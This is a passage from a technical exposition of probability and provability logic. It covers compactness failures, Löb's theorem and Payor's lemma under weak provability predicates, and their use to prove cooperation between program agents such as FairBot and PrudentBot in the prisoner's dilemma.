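Zhou calls it the Archimedean rule, after the property that no positive number is smaller than every fraction 1/n. The rule excludes the unfair lottery, where "ticket 2 wins" has probability at least s for every rational s below 1/3, but does not have probability at least 1/3.

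We can now derive the law of subtraction. Suppose A has probability at least r+s and A∧B has probability at most r, and let t be any number below s.

1. By axiom 5, A∧B does not have probability at least r+(s−t), because that is more than r.
2. If A∧¬B did not have probability at least t, then by axiom 4, A would not have probability at least r+(s−t)+t, which is r+s. But it does.
3. So A∧¬B has probability at least t.
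4. This holds for every t below s, so by the Archimedean rule A∧¬B has probability at least s.

The rule has infinitely many premises, so a proof that uses it is no longer a finite list of formulas. Whether we can avoid this depends on what we want the system to do.

Rules with finitely many premises are enough if we only want to prove all valid formulas. Heifetz and Mongin's rule has a single premise, and Zhou proved Lawrence Moss's conjecture that one premise of the Archimedean rule is enough if it is close enough to the conclusion. For any B and A, we can compute a positive ε such that if ⊢ B→L_{r−ε}A, then ⊢ B→L_rA. This works because we can check whether B can be true while A's probability is below r by solving finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If they have a solution, they have one with denominators small enough that A's probability is below r by more than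 ε.

The number ε has to depend on the formulas. If one ε worked for all of them, we could let B be L_{r−ε}A. The premise would be trivial, and the rule would yield L_{r−ε}A→L_rA, which is false whenever the probability of A is between r−ε and r.

Even a system with only finite proofs may need infinitely many schemas. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) studies a language whose basic formulas mean "A is at least as likely as B". It shows that no finite number of schemas axiomatizes the logic of this language, but finitely many are enough once formulas can add probabilities explicitly. Heifetz and Mongin's rule also has to cover lists of every length.

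### Why compactness fails

If we also want to derive everything that follows from an infinite set of premises, no system with finite proofs is enough. Zhou's example is a set of formulas that put the probability of p below 1/2 but at least 1/2−1/4ⁿ for every positive integer n (1/4, 7/16, 31/64 and so on). Any finite number of these formulas can be true together, because the probability of p can equal the largest lower bound among them, but the whole set cannot. The logic therefore lacks compactness, the property that a set of formulas can be true together if each of its finite subsets can.

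A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so a proof of a contradiction from the whole set would derive it from a finite subset that can be true, and the system would be unsound. *Logic with Imprecise and Conditional Probabilities* makes the same argument with a nonzero probability that is smaller than every member of a sequence that shrinks towards 0.

Kokkinis, Ognjanović and Studer therefore apply their version of the Archimedean rule to assumptions as well as theorems, but restrict Nec to theorems. This is justified because the Archimedean rule, unlike Nec, preserves truth at each world: if A has probability at least s at a world for every s below r, then it has probability at least r there. A rule that preserves truth at each world ordinarily has a valid axiom form, but here the axiom would need an infinitely long antecedent, "L_sA for every s below r". In a language of finite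 formulas, the principle can therefore be stated only as a rule.

With this rule, Kokkinis and colleagues obtain a system that derives every consequence of every set of premises. The probabilities in their system only have to be finitely additive. Type spaces also require countable additivity, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Zhou proved that the Archimedean rule is not enough for type spaces. Some sets of formulas are closed under the rule, and each of their finite subsets is satisfiable, but the formulas still cannot all be true together.

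Robert Goldblatt handled countable additivity with another infinitary rule. Kozen, Mardare and Panangaden cite a proof by Zhou and Ying that such logics do not derive all consequences without this rule. Meier's *An Infinitary Probability Logic for Type Spaces* allows infinitely long formulas as well as infinitary rules, and its system derives all consequences.

Zhou proved that compactness still fails when only a few thresholds are allowed, so that no sequence of them can approach 1/2. A simple example needs only the thresholds 1/2 and 1. Suppose Anna gives r a probability below 1/2, and there are infinitely many propositions q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. She is certain that no two of them are true together and that none is true together with r, and she gives r∨qᵢ a probability of at least 1/2 for every i. Each qᵢ must then have a probability of at least 1/2 minus the probability of r. Any finite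 number of them can meet this condition if the probability of r is close enough to 1/2, but infinitely many mutually exclusive propositions cannot all have at least the same positive probability.

*Strong Completeness of Coalgebraic Modal Logics* (2009) recovers compactness by replacing "at least" with "exactly" and leaving some probabilities undefined. If we instead add quantifiers over individuals, we can't even give every valid formula a finite proof. If we could, a computer program could list all the valid formulas, and *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) notes that no program can do this for first-order probability logic.

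### The logic of "probably"

Another tradition leaves numbers out of the language. Bruno de Finetti asked which relations of the form "A is at least as likely as B" come from a probability function, and conjectured that a few simple conditions suffice. The most important is that adding the same proposition to both sides, if it is incompatible with both, does not change the comparison. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample and the missing condition, which Dana Scott later put in a convenient form. This condition compares two lists of propositions that always contain equally many true ones, and it inspired Heifetz and Mongin's rule.

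Krister Segerberg turned the comparison into a modal operator in 1971, and Peter Gärdenfors simplified the logic in 1975. In Gärdenfors's version, □A abbreviates "A is at least as likely as a trivial truth", so it means that A has probability 1. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) returned to operators that apply to a single formula, with one for certainty and another for a probability strictly above a threshold c of at least 1/2. Because the threshold is strict, D holds even at c = 1/2, where the second operator means "more likely than not".

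MN and D do not capture everything that is true of such an operator. Suppose Anna believes that it is Monday and that it is raining in Lima, and suppose someone has tossed a coin. Consider two further propositions:

- At least two of "it is Monday", "it is raining in Lima" and "the coin landed heads" are true.
- At least two of "it is Monday", "it is raining in Lima" and "the coin did not land heads" are true.

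If it is Monday and raining, both propositions are true. If it is Monday or raining but not both, the coin makes exactly one proposition true. If it is neither, both propositions are false. The number of true propositions therefore always equals the number of Anna's two beliefs that are true, so the probabilities of the propositions have the same sum as the probabilities of her beliefs. If both beliefs reach the threshold, that sum is at least twice the threshold, so at least one of the propositions must reach it too. For example, if Monday and rain are independent and each has probability 0.9, and the coin is fair and independent of both, then each proposition has probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9.

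MN and D do not imply this. Suppose Anna again reads two newspapers without combining them, and one reports only that it is Monday and the other only that it is raining. Her beliefs satisfy Nec and RM as before, and they satisfy D because the reports are compatible. But neither report alone implies either of the two propositions, so she believes neither, and no probability function and threshold could produce her beliefs.

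The argument works for lists of any finite length and at every threshold. If two equally long lists always contain the same number of true formulas, and Anna believes every formula in the first, then she believes at least one in the second.

Other principles depend on the threshold. If n propositions cannot all be true, then at most n−1 of them are true at any world, so their probabilities add up to at most n−1. At least one therefore has probability (n−1)/n or less, and Anna cannot believe all of them if c is above (n−1)/n. For n = 2 this is D. For n = 3 it gives

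¬(□A∧□B∧□¬(A∧B))

which holds if c is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 it fails in the three-ticket lottery, where Anna believes of each ticket that it loses. With a threshold of 0.9, any nine of her beliefs can be true together, but ten need not be. The logic of "probability at least c" therefore changes with c, and raising the threshold makes larger sets of beliefs consistent without ever giving C.

Nothing so far requires Anna to know her own probabilities. In Harsanyi's type spaces for games, players do, and Heifetz and Mongin add two schemas for this:

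- L_rA→L₁L_rA
- ¬L_rA→L₁¬L_rA

The first gives axiom 4 for the threshold operator, because anything certain has probability at least c. When the box means certainty, Zhou identifies the resulting logic as KD45, which is K with D, 4 and the axiom ¬□A→□¬□A.

Such a reasoner also trusts itself in Demski's sense, as long as no sentence can refer to its own probability. If Anna believes A, she is certain that she does, so □A→A has the same probability as A, which is at least c. If she does not believe A, she is certain that she does not, so □A→A has probability 1. Either way, she believes □A→A.

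## Why does Löb's theorem need distribution as an axiom?

By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves □A→A also proves A. The theorem answered a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about a counterpart of Gödel's sentence. He asked whether a theory proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that ⊢ H↔□H. The equivalence alone doesn't settle this, because it holds both when H is true and provable and when H is neither. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the theory proves H, and that the half □H→H is enough. His derivability conditions come from the same paper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts.

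### The proof line by line

Suppose ⊢ □A→A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A".

1. ⊢ L↔(□L→A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ □L→□(□L→A), by RM from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□L→A)→(□□L→□A), **by K**.
4. ⊢ □L→□□L, by axiom 4.
5. ⊢ □L→□A, by PL from lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ □L→A, by PL from line 5 and the assumption □A→A.
7. ⊢ L, by PL from lines 1 and 6.
8. ⊢ □L, by Nec from line 7.
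9. ⊢ A, by modus ponens from lines 6 and 8.

Line 2 puts boxes on both sides of the theorem L→(□L→A), so RM is enough. Even RE would be enough, since L and □L→A are provably equivalent.

Line 3 distributes the box over □L→A, which is not yet a theorem. We only know that if L is provable, then so is □L→A. RM applies only to implications that are already theorems, so line 3 needs K, which also applies when the implication is only supposed to be provable. □L→A becomes a theorem in line 6, and RM would then give □□L→□A, but line 6 depends on line 3.

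K adds C to RM. If L is provable, then so are □L→A (line 2) and □L (line 4). By C, their conjunction is also provable. The conjunction implies A, so A is provable by RM.

### Nec, RM and 4 are not enough

No self-referential sentence, however clever, can get around line 3. As we saw, Kogure and Kurahashi constructed a provability predicate with the logic MNP4. It satisfies Nec, RM and 4, and the theory proves ¬□⊥. But ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥→⊥, so if Löb's theorem held for this predicate, the theory would prove ⊥. Since the theory is consistent, Löb's theorem fails for this predicate.

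When A is ⊥, L is Gödel's sentence, and the proof stops at the same point as the usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem, because without C it cannot combine □L and ¬□L into a contradiction inside the box. Such predicates for Peano Arithmetic also satisfy the rule form of K, but that does not help.

C is not enough without RM, because Löb's theorem also fails for Kurahashi's predicate that satisfies RE, C and 4 but not RM. The construction starts with a list of the ordinary theorems and keeps adding conjunctions of earlier sentences, □B for every earlier B, and sentences provably equivalent to earlier ones. It also fixes a sentence X that is not provably equivalent to any sentence of the form "this search eventually succeeds", and counts a sentence as provable only if it is listed before X turns up. X never turns up, because every sentence on the list is equivalent to one of that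 form.

By this definition, Peano Arithmetic proves ¬□X, and therefore □X→X. But X is not a theorem, because every theorem is equivalent to 0=0, which has the excluded form.

RE, C and 4 still give a weaker version of Löb's theorem. By line 1, L∧□L is equivalent to A∧□L. By 4 and C, □L implies □(L∧□L), which RE turns into □(A∧□L). Without RM, we cannot get from there to □A. Kurahashi's version therefore assumes that ⊢ □(A∧□B)→A for every B, and concludes that ⊢ A. When A is ⊥, A∧□B is equivalent to ⊥ for every B, so the assumption reduces to ⊢ ¬□⊥, and the result is the second incompleteness theorem.

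Kurahashi proved that K still gives Löb's theorem when axiom 4 is weakened to □A→□□□A. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to (□L∧□□L)→A. If L and □L are both provable, then □□L is also provable, because the weaker axiom gives □□□L from □L. A is therefore provable too.

However, this gives Löb's theorem only as a rule. The axiom form, □(□A→A)→□A, implies 4, so it does not hold for predicates that satisfy only the weaker axiom. Those predicates satisfy □(□□A→A)→□A instead. Kogure and Kurahashi credit Lorenzo Sacchetti with the general result, in which n boxes replace the two in □□A.

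Axiom 4 cannot go altogether, as the Rosser predicates that satisfy K show.

### FairBot

The best-known use of Löb's theorem for cooperation concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They might get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets more than 2 and leaves the cooperator with less than 1. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

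In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier work had found a program that no opponent can exploit, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But two such programs defect against each other if their code differs at all, even in ways that don't affect their behavior. Simulating the opponent does not work either, because two simulators would simulate each other without end.

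FairBot looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. No actual program can search through all proofs, so Barasz and colleagues represent the players as arithmetical formulas, and the formula for "FairBot cooperates" is true if a proof exists. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

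Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By definition, FairBot cooperates exactly when A is provable, so ⊢ A↔□A, which makes A a Henkin sentence. In particular, ⊢ □A→A, so Löb's theorem gives ⊢ A. FairBot therefore cooperates with itself, although the definition seems to allow mutual defection as well. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result.

The argument fails if we define FairBot with an MNP4 predicate. DefectBot always defects, so the theory refutes "DefectBot cooperates with DefectBot", and it also proves that this sentence is not provable in the MNP4 sense. The sentence is therefore provably equivalent to its own provability, just like A, so ⊢ A↔□A no longer guarantees that A is true.

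Suppose two FairBots with different code play each other. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. ⊢ □B→A and ⊢ □A→B, by the definitions of the two programs.
2. ⊢ (□A∧□B)→(A∧B), by PL from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(A∧B)→(□A∧□B), by RM.
4. ⊢ □(A∧B)→(A∧B), by PL from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ A∧B, by Löb's theorem from line 4.

Only line 5 needs K. Line 3 removes a conjunct, which RM always allows.

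The two versions may use different proof systems. One could search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the other in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain Peano Arithmetic. If Peano Arithmetic proves A∧B, each program finds the proof it searches for. So line 4 holds for provability in Peano Arithmetic, which therefore proves A∧B.

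### Why PrudentBot needs a stronger system

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It could safely defect and get more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent if two conditions hold:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

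PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which states that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot should pass the second condition. It defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. However, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that there is no such proof. "DefectBot cooperates" is equivalent to ⊥, so Peano Arithmetic would have to prove ¬□⊥, which Löb's theorem rules out. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

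The same is true of PrudentBot's behaviour towards DefectBot. If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both conditions, it could not prove that a copy of itself defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against the copy.

With PA+1, Peano Arithmetic can prove that the second condition holds, because it can check the PA+1 proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot exactly when FairBot provably cooperates with it, and vice versa. The same was true of the two FairBots, so both agents cooperate here too. PrudentBot cooperates with itself for the same reason.

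Using a still stronger system for the second condition would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable, but the first condition has to stay in the weaker system.

In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski objects to this dependence on proof strength. If a reasoner is confident that two proof systems are sound, its choice between them should not matter much, yet that choice can decide whether agents cooperate. FairBot largely avoids the problem, since different versions of it can use different systems. PrudentBot does not, because replacing PA+1 with Peano Arithmetic makes it defect against a copy of itself instead of cooperating.

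### Löb's proof with probabilities

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong examined what happens to Löb's proof when high probability replaces provability. As before, □_a A means that A has probability at least 1−a. The probabilistic version of the theorem would be that, for any a below 1, if ⊢ □_a A→A then ⊢ A.

Armstrong's three principles correspond to Nec, K and 4:

- If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □_a A for every positive a.
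- ⊢ □_a(A→B)→(□_b A→□_{a+b} B)
- ⊢ □_a A→□_e □_{a+s} A, for all positive e and s.

The second is the additive law for distribution. The third is introspection with two kinds of error. If Anna gives A a probability of at least 0.95, then for any number below 0.95, such as 0.949, she is almost certain that the probability she gives A is at least that number. But she may not be almost certain that it is at least 0.95. Here e is how far she is from certainty, and s is the slack in the probability she ascribes to herself. Armstrong took this principle from a theory by Paul Christiano, in which a reasoner knows its own probabilities to any desired precision but not exactly.

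Suppose ⊢ □_a A→A, and choose some b smaller than a. The self-referential sentence L now mentions b, and s has to be smaller than b.

1. ⊢ L↔(□_b L→A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ □_{b−s} L→□_{b−s}(□_b L→A), by RM from line 1.
3. ⊢ □_{b−s}(□_b L→A)→(□_e □_b L→□_{b−s+e} A), by the additive law.
4. ⊢ □_{b−s} L→□_e □_b L, by introspection with slack s.
5. ⊢ □_{b−s} L→□_{b−s+e} A, by PL from lines 2, 3 and 4.
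6. ⊢ □_{b−s} L→A, by line 5 and the assumption, as long as b−s+e is at most a.

(Armstrong's version also loses a little in line 2, but RM costs nothing for ordinary probabilities.)

To conclude L from line 1, we would need □_b L→A. Line 6 gives only □_{b−s} L→A, which requires L to have a higher probability. For example, let a = 0.1, b = 0.05, and e = s = 0.01. Line 6 then gives A if L has probability at least 0.96, but L is equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.95, then A". If the probability of L is 0.955, line 6 does not apply, so we cannot derive L.

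If s were 0, line 6 would let us derive L from line 1, then □_b L by Nec, and finally A.

The loss from distribution is harmless here because it increases the permitted error for A from 0.04 to 0.05, and the assumption tolerates up to 0.1. The error e is harmless for the same reason. But the slack s affects L itself. Line 4 has to end with the same □_b L that occurs inside L, so it has to start from a higher probability. Making s smaller narrows this gap but never closes it. Changing b does not help, because b also changes in L.

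### A contradiction with probability 0

The failure of one proof does not show that the theorem is false, so Armstrong gave a counterexample. Suppose the system can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and let F be a contradiction.

1. ⊢ ¬F, because F is a contradiction.
2. ⊢ P(¬F) = 1, by Nec for probabilities.
3. ⊢ P(F) = 0, by line 2 and the sum rule.
4. ⊢ ¬□_b F for every b below 1, because □_b F would require F to have a probability of at least 1−b, which is positive.
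5. ⊢ □_b F→F, by PL from line 4.

The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would then give ⊢ F. So that version fails for every b below 1 in any consistent system that can carry out these five steps. This is the counterexample from MNP4 again, since line 4 is a graded form of ¬□⊥.

Armstrong's own system may prove only that the probability of ¬F is arbitrarily close to 1, which is enough for line 4. This leaves one version of the theorem open, which assumes ⊢ P(A)>0→A, so that any positive probability would guarantee A. If the system proves that F has probability exactly 0, as in line 3, this version fails too.

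The counterexample also shows why the slack s in introspection cannot be 0. If it were, the proof of Löb's theorem would go through, and the theorem together with line 5 would make the system inconsistent. A system that knows that P(A) and P(¬A) add up to 1 must therefore be slightly unsure of its own probabilities, at least for some self-referential sentences.

A FairBot that cooperates when its opponent is likely enough to cooperate is thus not guaranteed to cooperate with itself. If A is "this FairBot cooperates with itself", then ⊢ A↔□_b A. But ⊢ F↔□_b F also holds, because both sides are refutable, so the equivalence alone doesn't determine whether the FairBot cooperates or defects.

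### Does distribution or introspection break the proof?

Demski instead traces the problem to the single threshold that *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* uses throughout. With only one threshold, distribution leads only to the weakened belief described earlier. At a threshold of 0.9, distribution guarantees only that B has a probability above 0.8. Demski calls this "very similar to how probabilistic Löb fails".

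Demski and Armstrong are both right, because they allow different things to vary. With a single threshold of 0.9, line 3 of the original proof is invalid. Suppose L passes the threshold and introspection works perfectly, so □L→A and □L pass it too. A's probability may still be only a little over 0.8, but the assumption □A→A applies only if that probability reaches 0.9.

Armstrong's assumption is stronger because it guarantees A even when the probability of A is lower than the probability in L. This allows for the loss from distribution, so the proof gets past line 3 and fails only because of the slack in introspection.

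A coherent reasoner with a fixed threshold cannot have exact introspection either. Suppose the threshold is above 1/2, so that D holds, and take Gödel's sentence, with ⊢ G↔¬□G. If □G holds, RE gives □¬□G and axiom 4 gives □□G, which contradicts D. So ⊢ ¬□G, hence ⊢ G, and Nec gives ⊢ □G, which contradicts ⊢ ¬□G. The reasoner therefore lacks both K and exact introspection for self-referential sentences, and lacking either one is enough to block Löb's proof.

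### When the grade is the length of a proof

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem graded by proof length, in which □_k A means that A has a proof of at most k characters. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), describes it as a theorem about proof systems with limited computational resources, such as software that verifies other programs.

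Every step of reasoning makes proofs longer:

- **Nec.** If A has a proof of n characters, the system proves □_n A. For a given proof, this takes a fixed number of characters.
- **Distribution.** Joining a proof of A→B to a proof of A by modus ponens gives □_a(A→B)→(□_b A→□_{a+b+c} B), where c is the length of the extra step.
- **Instances.** If one proof shows that A(k) holds for every number k, we get a proof for a particular k by writing that number in. A number k has roughly log k digits, so the cost is a multiple of log k.
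- **Introspection.** ⊢ □_k A→□_{e(k)} □_k A, where e(k) is the number of characters needed to verify a proof of k characters.

In the introspection principle, the inner box keeps its index k. A mechanical check can determine whether a text is a proof of A with at most k characters, so the system can verify the bound exactly and needs no slack corresponding to s. Only the outer box needs a larger index, e(k), and Armstrong's proof could also handle larger outer indices.

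Critch's theorem concerns a formula A(k) about a number k, and an increasing computable function f that sets the permitted proof length. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than e(C log k) for every constant C. If the system proves that □_{f(k)} A(k)→A(k) for all k above some number, then it also proves A(k) for all k above some possibly larger number.

The condition lets us choose a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that e(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). We can then follow the usual proof and add up the costs, where C stands for a large enough constant:

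1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula L(k) with ⊢ L(k)↔(□_{g(k)} L(k)→A(k)) for all k.
2. This equivalence has a single proof for all k, so the instance for a particular k costs C log k. If L(k) has a proof of g(k) characters, then □_{g(k)} L(k)→A(k) has one of g(k) + C log k.
3. By introspection, □_{g(k)} L(k) then has a proof of e(g(k)) characters.
4. By distribution, A(k) has a proof of g(k) + e(g(k)) + C log k characters.
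5. For large k, this total is below f(k), so the assumption gives A(k). We have shown that □_{g(k)} L(k)→A(k), and L(k) follows by line 1.
6. Steps 1 to 5 are a single proof that L(k) holds for all large k. Its instance for a particular k costs C log k, which is below g(k) when k is large. So □_{g(k)} L(k) holds, and A(k) follows by step 5.

Suppose verifying a proof of n characters takes n² characters, C is 100, f(k) is k, and g(k) is the cube root of k. If k is a million, g(k) is 100 and C log k is about 2,000 (with logarithms to base 2), so the proof of L(k) is too long and step 6 fails. If k is a trillion, g(k) is 10,000 and C log k is about 4,000, so step 6 works. The total in step 4 is about 100 million, far below the limit of a trillion.

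A counterexample like the one about contradictions shows why the theorem needs a variable k. For any particular k, Peano Arithmetic can prove that no text of up to k characters is a proof of ⊥, by going through all of them. So it proves ¬□_k ⊥, and hence □_k ⊥→⊥. Löb's theorem is therefore false for a single fixed proof length, just as it is for a single fixed probability.

But Critch's theorem requires one proof that covers all large k. When A(k) is ⊥, this would be a proof that no text of any length proves ⊥, and Peano Arithmetic has no such proof if it is consistent. With probabilities, the same short argument rules out □_b F for every b below 1, so the theorem would still fail if we required one proof that covers every such b.

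### FairBots with a search limit

Barasz and colleagues had already noted that a FairBot with a large enough search limit would cooperate with itself, because of bounded versions of Löb's theorem. Critch worked out such a result in detail. FairBot_k checks all texts of up to k characters, and cooperates if one of them is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

Let A(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". By the program's definition, a single proof establishes □_k A(k)→A(k) for all k. So the theorem applies with f(k) = k, and FairBot_k cooperates with itself for all k above some threshold, provided that e(C log k) grows more slowly than k for every C. This holds if e is polynomial but not if it is exponential.

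The proof from Löb's theorem can be short enough for FairBot_k to find because it does not record each step of the search, and its length grows only in proportion to log k. The simplest way to prove what a program does is to write down every step of its computation. For FairBot_k, that record could be far longer than k characters, because FairBot_k may have to check a number of texts that grows exponentially with k.

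Critch also lets the two programs differ in their code and in their search limits. The code of a program with limit n contains the number n, which takes about log n characters to write. If n is so large that log n exceeds the opponent's limit m, the opponent can't prove that the program cooperates, because the statement alone is too long. Critch therefore allows a program with parameter m to search for proofs of up to m + G(l) characters, where l is the length of the opponent's code and G is a function that grows fast enough.

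Any two programs that cooperate whenever a proof within this limit exists will cooperate with each other, as long as both parameters are above some threshold. Their code and parameters can differ. Choosing such a program can also be an equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs. If the proof system proves only truths, a FairBot of this kind defects against any program that defects against it, so a player who switches to a defecting program gets mutual defection.

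## Why does Payor's lemma need only a rule?

In weak logics, the proof of Löb's theorem stops at the line that distributes the box over an implication that is not yet a theorem. James Payor found a lemma that supports similar cooperation proofs and has no such line. Critch presented it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023):

if ⊢ □(□A→A)→A, then ⊢ A

In Demski's terms, □A→A is reliability and □(□A→A) is trust. Löb's theorem assumes that A is true if we believe it. Payor's lemma assumes that A is true if we trust ourselves about it. The proof takes six lines:

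1. ⊢ A→(□A→A), by PL.
2. ⊢ □A→□(□A→A), **by RM** from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□A→A)→A, the assumption.
4. ⊢ □A→A, by PL from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□A→A), **by Nec** from line 4.
6. ⊢ A, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 5.

Only line 2 distributes a box over an implication, and that implication is a tautology, so RM is enough. The proof works in MN, without K, C or 4. It also doesn't construct a self-referential sentence. We need the diagonal lemma only to find an interesting A that satisfies the assumption, such as a sentence about programs that reason about each other.

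Critch's post cites "necessitation and distributivity" for line 2, the same principles as for Löb's theorem. It presents the lemma mainly as a shortcut that takes about 6 lines of logic instead of about 18. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* pointed out that the lemma can also be proved from weaker principles.

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so Payor's lemma follows from Löb's theorem wherever that theorem holds. In GL, the assumptions of the lemma and the theorem are equivalent, because Löb's axiom and line 2 together make □(□A→A) equivalent to □A. They are not equivalent for the MNP4 predicates, where ⊢ □⊥→⊥ is a counterexample to Löb's theorem but not to Payor's lemma. By Nec the theory also proves □(□⊥→⊥), so it cannot prove the lemma's assumption, □(□⊥→⊥)→⊥, unless it is inconsistent.

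### Why the lemma needs both rules

Without Nec, the lemma fails for a reasoner who believes nothing. Every formula that starts with a box is false for this reasoner, so RM, K and 4 hold trivially. The assumption □(□A→A)→A is also true for every A, including ⊥, so the lemma would let us derive ⊥.

Without RM, two worlds are enough for a counterexample. Let W = {1, 2}, and let A be false at both worlds. The list at 1 consists of W and the empty set, and the list at 2 consists of W alone.

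- Nec and RE hold, because W is on both lists and neighbourhood models always satisfy RE. C holds because the overlap of W and the empty set is the empty set, which is on the list at 1.
- □A is true at 1 and false at 2, because A is true at no world and only the list at 1 contains the empty set.
- □A→A is therefore true only at 2. The set {2} is on neither list, so □(□A→A) is false at both worlds.
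- The assumption □(□A→A)→A is then true at both worlds, although A is false at both.

At world 1 the reasoner believes A without believing the weaker statement □A→A, so line 2 of the proof fails. Axiom 4 doesn't help. If we add {1} to the list at 1, the model satisfies 4 as well as Nec, RE and C, and the lemma still fails.

### The axiom form needs more

*Comparing Payor & Löb* states Payor's lemma, like Löb's theorem, both as a rule and as one formula. With a box on each side, the axiom form is

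□(□(□A→A)→A)→□A

K does not prove the axiom form of Payor's lemma. The three-world model that refuted Löb's axiom is also a counterexample to this form. In it, only v is accessible from w, only u from v, and none from u, and p is false everywhere. At u, □p→p is false. So □(□p→p) is false at v, which makes □(□p→p)→p true there. Since v is the only world accessible from w, the antecedent of the axiom form is true at w, but its consequent, □p, is false there.

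K4 does prove it. Let Q stand for □(□A→A)→A:

1. ⊢ Q→(□A→A), by PL, since RM gives □A→□(□A→A).
2. ⊢ □Q→□(□A→A), by RM from line 1.
3. ⊢ (Q∧□Q)→A, by PL from line 2.
4. ⊢ □Q→□(Q∧□Q), **by 4 and C**.
5. ⊢ □Q→□A, by RM from line 3, and PL with line 4.

Adding 4 to MN without C is not enough. Consider worlds w, 1, 2 and 3, with p true only at 1:

- At 1 and 3, the list consists of all sets that contain 1.
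- At 2, it consists of the set of all worlds alone.
- At w, it consists of all sets that contain 1 and at least one of 2 and 3.

These lists satisfy the conditions for RM, □⊤ and 4. The formula □p is true at 1 and 3, so □p→p is false only at 3. □(□p→p) is then true everywhere except at 2, so Q is true at exactly 1 and 2. The set {1, 2} is on the list at w and {1} is not, so at w □Q is true and □p is false.

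A reasoner with Nec and RM therefore has Payor's lemma as a rule about its theorems, but it may lack the corresponding principle about its beliefs, even if it always knows what it believes.

### A group that checks whether it can trust itself

Critch used the lemma to prove cooperation among any number of agents. Suppose there are three. Let Aᵢ mean that agent i cooperates, and let E be A₁∧A₂∧A₃. Each agent has its own proof system, which contains Peano Arithmetic. □ᵢX means that agent i's system proves X, and □X means that all three systems prove X.

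Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group is reliable about its own cooperation:

⊢ □ᵢ(□E→E)→Aᵢ, for i = 1, 2 and 3

Mutual cooperation follows in three lines:

1. ⊢ (□₁(□E→E)∧□₂(□E→E)∧□₃(□E→E))→(A₁∧A₂∧A₃), by PL from the three conditions.
2. ⊢ □(□E→E)→E, by the definitions of □ and E.
3. ⊢ E, by Payor's lemma.

Line 3 requires the combined box to obey Nec and RM, which it does because each of the three boxes does. The lemma doesn't require the combined box to belong to a single proof system, though commenters on Critch's post debated whether it must. Such a system does exist if each agent adds finitely many axioms to Peano Arithmetic. Its one extra axiom states that all of the first agent's axioms hold, or all of the second's, or all of the third's. But the lemma still applies if one agent searches for proofs and another relies on probabilities, as long as each agent's box obeys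 the two rules.

### Payor's lemma with probabilities

Demski carried the lemma over to uncertain belief in March 2023. The language has a symbol p for the reasoner's own probabilities, and *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* makes two assumptions about it:

- If ⊢ A, then ⊢ p(A) = 1.
- If ⊢ A→B, then ⊢ p(A) ≤ p(B).

Let □A mean p(A) > c, for a fixed c strictly between 0 and 1. The first assumption gives Nec and the second gives RM, so the six-line proof works unchanged for every such c.

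Both assumptions look like ordinary laws of probability, but we still need to check that they are consistent here, because the system itself has to prove the probability statements, even for sentences that mention p.

Kumar applied the result to a group whose members have different thresholds, such as 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Here □ uses the highest threshold, 0.9, and □ᵢ uses agent i's own. The conditions are the same as Critch's. If □E→E has a probability above 0.9, it passes everyone's threshold, so ⊢ □(□E→E)→E. The lemma then gives ⊢ E, which means the system proves that all the agents cooperate, even though they act on uncertain beliefs.

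This argument assumes that the agents share one probability function, although Kumar introduces a separate one for each. Critch's combined box removes the need for this assumption. If □X means that every agent gives X a probability above its own threshold, Nec and RM still hold, so the proof still works.

### Agents that sometimes fail

A commenter on Kumar's post, dranorter, extended the result to agents that only probably cooperate once their threshold is satisfied. Let F be the sentence "E has a probability above w". The agents now consider whether the group is reliable about F, and the conditions become:

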